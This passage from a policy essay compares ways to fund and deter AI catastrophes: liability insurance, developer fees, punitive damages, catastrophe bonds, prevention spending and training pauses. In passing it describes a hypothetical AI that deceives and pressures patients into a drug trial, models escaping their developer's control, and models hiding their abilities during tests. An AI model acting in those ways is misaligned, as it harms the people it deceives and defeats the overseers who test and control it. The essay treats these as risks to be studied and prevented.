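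### What each design repairs

None of these designs can undo irreparable harm, though they may make it less likely if they reward developers for taking care. Most of them help when there is no loss history. Friedman's scheme doesn't need a rate set in advance because rivals pay after the damage is known, whereas insurers and investors have to estimate one. Tracing the harm to its source remains difficult under all of these designs. Exclusive liability settles who pays once investigators know which model was involved, and a bond with a measurable trigger can pay before they finish, but someone still has to connect the event to AI.

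"Yes" in the table means that the design makes the assumption hold, up to the design's financial limit. For a government backstop, that limit is the amount the state can still borrow after the catastrophe.

| Design | Harm can be repaired | Cause can be traced | A rate can be set | Largest loss is within reach | Someone solvent can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped liability with insurance (Trout) | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
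| Shared residual liability (Friedman) | No | No | Not needed | Partly | Partly |
| Developers' mutual (Dattani, Trout and Kvist) | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Catastrophe bonds (Reti and Weil) | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Staged federal backstop (CSIS) | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Combined layers (Trout and colleagues) | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |

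## Charging for risk before any harm occurs

Insurance, shared liability and catastrophe bonds pay out after a disaster, and no payout can undo an extinction. A government could instead charge developers for the risk they create, whether or not a disaster follows. Trout and Weil each proposed a way to do this in 2024. Trout's plan would charge developers when they train a model, while Weil's would charge them when a model causes a small accident that could have been far worse.

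### A fee for every training run

Trout calls the scheme the AI Disaster Insurance Program. The government would cover disasters that private insurers can't, and every developer that trained models using more than a set amount of effective compute would have to join. Effective compute is the number of calculations in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. If a new method gets the same result from half as many calculations, each calculation counts double, so developers can't avoid the charge by training more efficiently.

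The program would repeat these steps, perhaps every year:

1. A government agency, such as the Department of Homeland Security, describes several disasters and estimates how much harm each would do.
2. Experts and developers estimate how likely a model trained with a given amount of effective compute is to cause each disaster. The Bayesian Truth Serum rewards them for honest answers.
3. The agency uses the harm and the probability to set a scale of fees, which stays fixed until the next survey.
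4. Developers pay a fee for each training run. A developer that skipped the latest survey can't train a frontier model at all.
5. The government spends some of the revenue on safety research.

Suppose the survey gives a model of today's size a 0.1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and a model with ten times the effective compute a 0.4 percent chance. The fees would be $1 billion and $4 billion. A developer would train the larger model only if it expected that model to earn at least $3 billion more than the smaller one, after other costs.

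The US government once charged nuclear plants for indemnity by multiplying their maximum power output by a fixed rate. Trout points out that this fee could only have influenced the size of the plants that owners built. Trout's own fee has some of the same weakness, because the sample survey question describes an AI only by the amount of compute used to train it, not by who trained it. Two developers with equally large models would then pay the same fee, even if only one of them tested its model carefully. Trout does mention individual fees, so the survey could cover each company separately, but outside experts may know little about a model that is still in training.

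A developer also pays when it trains a model, but much of the danger depends on how it later releases and monitors that model. Once it has paid, it owes nothing more for being careless, and the government covers its largest losses. Trout prefers a direct government indemnity because it removes the insurer between the government and the developer, but the insurer is the company with the best reason to send inspectors. Trout would give the program an expiration date or shift more of the risk to private companies as they learn to manage it.

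### Matching developers' research money

Safety research can help every developer, so each has a reason to let the others pay for it. Trout would use the fees to match developers' contributions through quadratic financing, a method that Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl published in 2019. If developers contribute c₁, c₂ and so on, the project receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²,

and the government pays whatever the contributions don't cover.

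If one developer gives a project $100 million, the government adds nothing. If four developers give $25 million each, the government adds $300 million, for a total of $400 million. The formula favors projects with broad support on the assumption that their research is useful to the whole industry.

Matching also gives each developer a better reason to contribute. Suppose four developers benefit equally from a project. Without matching, a developer that adds a dollar gets back only a quarter of the value of the research it buys. With matching, if all four contribute equally, another dollar from one of them adds about $4 to the project, so that developer's share is about $1.

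However, developers could exploit the match. Suppose two developers each plan to spend $100 million on their own safety labs. If each gives half of its money to the other's lab, each lab receives $200 million, and the government pays $200 million in total without changing anyone's research plans. A single developer could also pose as several contributors.

Trout says only that the method needs "basic defenses" against both tricks. False identities should be easy to catch among a handful of frontier developers, as long as the agency counts a company and its subsidiaries as one contributor. Swaps are harder to catch because they can look like real cooperation. The agency could refuse to match money for labs that a contributor owns, or reduce the match for developers that repeatedly fund the same projects. But with only five developers, reducing the match would often penalize companies that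 honestly agreed about which research was useful.

Trout expects projects to need little vetting, because developers will back the research that lowers their fees. But the fees depend on what experts believe, so research that reassures the experts would save developers as much money as research that makes models safer.

### Damages for a near miss

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into joining, and some of them become ill. The patients can sue for their injuries. Weil would make the developer pay punitive damages on top of compensation, because a system that would deceive people might have done something much worse.

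Suppose the injuries cost $10 million, and by releasing the system the developer also created a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss. The expected value of that larger loss is $100 million, so the developer would owe that amount in punitive damages as well as the $10 million in compensation.

When several people sue, Weil divides the punitive damages with a formula:

S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

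- S is one plaintiff's punitive damages.
- N is the expected loss from disasters too large to compensate, or $100 million in the example.
- C_P is the plaintiff's own loss, and C_T is the total loss that the developer should have expected from smaller accidents.
- E_P measures how closely the injury is related to the larger danger. It is 1 if precautions that halve this kind of injury also halve the risk of disaster, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10 percent.
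- E_A is the average of that measure across all the injuries.

For example, half of the $10 million might be for patients whom the system deceived, and half for patients who received the wrong dose because of a clerical error. If E_P is 0.8 for deception and 0.2 for the dosing error, the deceived patients receive $80 million in punitive damages and those given the wrong dose receive $20 million. A developer that fixed only the dosing errors would save $5 million in compensation but would still owe most of the $100 million in punitive damages, because those errors have little to do with the larger danger.

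The result depends heavily on how a jury measures C_T. Suppose the trial had only a 10 percent chance of injuring anyone, so the expected loss from smaller accidents was $1 million. The formula then sets punitive damages at $1 billion. That gives the developer the right incentive, since a 10 percent chance of owing $1 billion costs $100 million on average. But Weil also suggests that juries could add up the harm the system did. Punitive damages would then be $100 million, and the developer would expect to pay only $10 million for creating a $100 million risk.

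Trout objects that this use of punitive damages would be unprecedented, would require a major change in tort law, and might violate the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be constitutional. The ratio is 10 to 1 in the simplest version of the example and 100 to 1 in the version with the better incentive. Weil acknowledged the limit on ratios in an interview with Filan (2024), *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, and added that current law also requires malice or recklessness. A legislature could remove the recklessness requirement and write a formula for juries to follow, but the constitutional limits would still apply.

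Trout objects on practical grounds that courts would struggle to identify which accidents are related to a larger danger, that their estimates would vary widely, and that developers might consider good lawyers a less risky investment than safety. Weil replies that juries already put a price on pain and suffering after hearing from opposing experts. Weil thinks errors in individual awards are acceptable as long as juries aren't biased in one direction, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average.

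This reply is weaker for very large awards. Suppose the right award is $100 billion, and juries are equally likely to choose $10 billion or $190 billion. The average award is right, but a developer with $100 billion in assets can't pay more than that, so it expects to pay only $55 billion.

Awards could easily reach tens of billions of dollars. Weil gives the example of a system with a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction, for which the developer would owe a millionth of the value of everyone's survival. At $10 million a life, that is about $80 billion. If the developer also has a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion, it gains $50 billion on average by going ahead, while the world as a whole loses $30 billion. The $80 billion charge would change the developer's decision only if the developer or its insurer could pay it. Weil wants to make liability insurance compulsory, but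 told Filan that policies tend to cover no more than around $10 billion.

### How much prevention is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the $10 million that US agencies commonly use as the value of a life. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the US economy produces per person in a year. Jones also notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which killed about 0.3 percent of the people at risk.

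In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction that arrives after ten years. The main version makes four assumptions:

- Without any spending, the risk is 1 percent.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- An entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- The welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

In the model, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time moves that amount to as low as 5.9 percent, if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, or as high as 29.5 percent, if the model also values a future population as large as today's. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, and the best amount averaged 8.1 percent. It was zero in a third of the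 simulations, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

These recommendations look too high by the paper's own figures. Jones calculates that eliminating all of the removable risk would be worth 60 percent of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs 158 percent of one year's GDP and eliminates only two-thirds of that risk. The March 2025 version of the paper seems to treat a one-time benefit as if people received it every year. When costs and benefits are measured in the same units, the first dollar of spending in the main version yields safety worth about 40 cents, so the best amount to spend would be zero.

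Prevention could still be an excellent investment, because the assumption about what money can achieve is very pessimistic. It implies that spending roughly $30 trillion, a year of US GDP, would remove only a quarter of the total risk. If $100 billion could lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, the benefit to Americans alone would be worth about $3.4 trillion. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. Shulman and Thornley also argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the distant future.

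### When it pays to wait

Jones assumes that developers will build advanced AI and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, a 2024 paper by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, studies how quickly society should adopt a technology with large benefits and large risks. According to Jones, it shows that delay can be the best policy when the damage is irreversible.

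Delay has value because people can learn about the danger before they commit themselves. Suppose an AI system would produce $100 billion in benefits a year for 20 years, but has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. If it is, the damage appears after one year and people stop using it. A year of testing would reveal the danger in advance. Ignoring interest, the expected net benefits are:

| If the system is dangerous | Adopt now | Test for a year first |
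|---|---|---|
| Damage ends at $500 billion once people switch it off | $1.76 trillion | $1.71 trillion |
| Damage continues and reaches $5 trillion | $1.31 trillion | $1.71 trillion |

Adopting the system and correcting mistakes later is slightly better than testing first if people can stop the damage. If they can't, a year of testing is worth $400 billion, but that advantage disappears if the tests reveal nothing.

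Acemoglu and Lensman's results for taxes and regulation depend on whether the damage passes certain thresholds. Carpenter and colleagues ask how anyone would estimate that damage and whether policymakers would ever do so before it occurred.

### A fee that a rich developer can pay

Suppose officials think a new model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, so they charge the developer a $10 billion fee to train it. The developer expects to make $50 billion, so it pays the fee and trains the model. If the officials are right, society gains $40 billion on average. If the real chance is 10 percent, society loses $50 billion on average, and the developer can point out that it paid the official fee. The correct fee would have been $100 billion, which is more than the developer expected to make, so it would not have trained the model.

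Officials could also charge too much. If the real chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is 0.1 percent, the expected harm is $1 billion. A $10 billion fee would then block a model that would earn $5 billion, for a net benefit of $4 billion.

Even a correct fee may not improve safety quickly. Anthropic had plenty of cash in November 2026, but it still had to take people and time away from other work. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical employees from making models more capable to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

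The delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Staff can count repaired software flaws, but it is much harder to tell whether a model has become less likely to deceive people. New safety researchers also take years to train, so a fund that suddenly doubled research budgets might mostly raise salaries at first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that investing in prevention wasn't enough, and that developers also had to slow their models' progress so prevention could keep up.

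### Rules that stop a model

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would sometimes stop developers from training or releasing a model, however much they were willing to pay. According to a summary in *AI* (Parekh, 2026), government testers or licensed private ones could block both a model's release and its training inside the company. Developers also couldn't train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

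In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for government power to block or deter the deployment of dangerous models. The power over training goes further, which matters because a model could escape before its developer releases it. In September, Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

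Amodei also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help build its successor. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Anthropic has adopted a waiting period of only 14 days, during which its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work.

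Competition helps explain the difference. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called even a six-week delay "very substantial" when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer is more likely to accept a 90-day wait if its rivals have to wait too.

A 90-day waiting period delays even a developer rich enough to pay a $10 billion fee from cash. It also doesn't require anyone to estimate the chance of a $1 trillion loss. Officials only have to decide which models are significantly more capable, though developers would surely dispute these decisions. As in the example of the year of testing, the wait is useful only if people learn something from it.

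In a 1974 paper, Martin Weitzman compared charging firms a fee for a harmful activity with limiting how much of it they can do. When a government is unsure what it would cost firms to cut back, a fee works better if each additional unit of the activity does about the same harm, and a limit works better if that harm rises steeply. A fee therefore suits risks such as AI-enabled fraud, which probably grow gradually as models improve. A limit is better if a model just capable enough to escape its developer's control is far more dangerous than one slightly less capable.

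Weil doubts that officials can make good yes-or-no decisions. Weil told Filan that a tax might work well if officials could measure each model's risk perfectly, but that they could then just decide which models to allow. Weil would rather have a regulator estimate the most harm a model could do and require that much insurance. The developer could release the model if it found an insurer whose premium it could afford. The requirement would work like a price if the worst case were $10 billion, but it would amount to a ban if the worst case were $1 trillion, because no insurer could provide that much coverage.

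Amodei is open to limiting the computing power that developers use for AI research, but prefers to block models that lack adequate safeguards. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that he prefers this because a developer can end such a pause by making its technology safer. A limit on computing power would treat careful and careless developers alike. Amodei suggested that Congress let a federal AI standards center decide when a pause is warranted.

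David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued in August that an approval agency would create "long queues" and put the United States at a disadvantage to China, which wouldn't adopt the same limits (Fortune (2026)). A 90-day delay could set back medical research if the new model would have sped it up. Large fees would also put American developers at a disadvantage, though only by costing them money. Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable."

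Using both fees and stopping rules could create a conflict of interest. A fund that receives $4 billion whenever a developer trains a large model would lose that revenue when a regulator blocks a training run. Congress would have reason to separate the agency that collects the fees from the one that can stop the training.

### What a fund could buy in advance

A fund that saved $1 billion a year for ten years could pay for 1 percent of a $1 trillion loss. If it spent the $1 billion each year on prevention instead, it would break even by lowering the yearly chance of that loss from 1 percent to 0.9 percent.

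Some of the money could go to research that developers have little commercial reason to support, such as ways to detect a model that hides its abilities during tests. The fund could also pay independent testers, so they don't depend on the companies they assess. Anthropic's June policy paper called for ensuring that evaluators have enough funding and access to models. Testers would also need money to retest models after release, because users keep finding new ways around safeguards.

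The fund could also pay for the ability to respond. Hospitals could keep offline copies of their records and practice working without their networks. Power companies could buy spare transformers, since replacements ordered after an attack can take years to arrive. For an outbreak, the fund could support laboratories that identify new pathogens and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. If a model escaped, cloud companies would need staff on duty with the ability and permission to shut down the computers running it.

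Stockpiles of masks, tests and drugs would save time in a pandemic, but they need regular spending. The US national stockpile gave out most of its N95 masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and hadn't replaced them when Covid-19 arrived. A yearly levy could pay for replacements if Congress didn't divert the money in years without a pandemic.

These preparations work whether or not AI caused the emergency. Nobody has to trace an outbreak to a particular model before a nurse can use a mask. Developers could fairly object that masks also protect people from natural pandemics, so general taxes should cover part of the cost.

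Money spent on prevention also isn't available to victims later. If the fund took in $1 billion a year and spent half of it on prevention, it would need 20 years instead of 10 to save $10 billion for hospitals and families harmed by a cyberattack.
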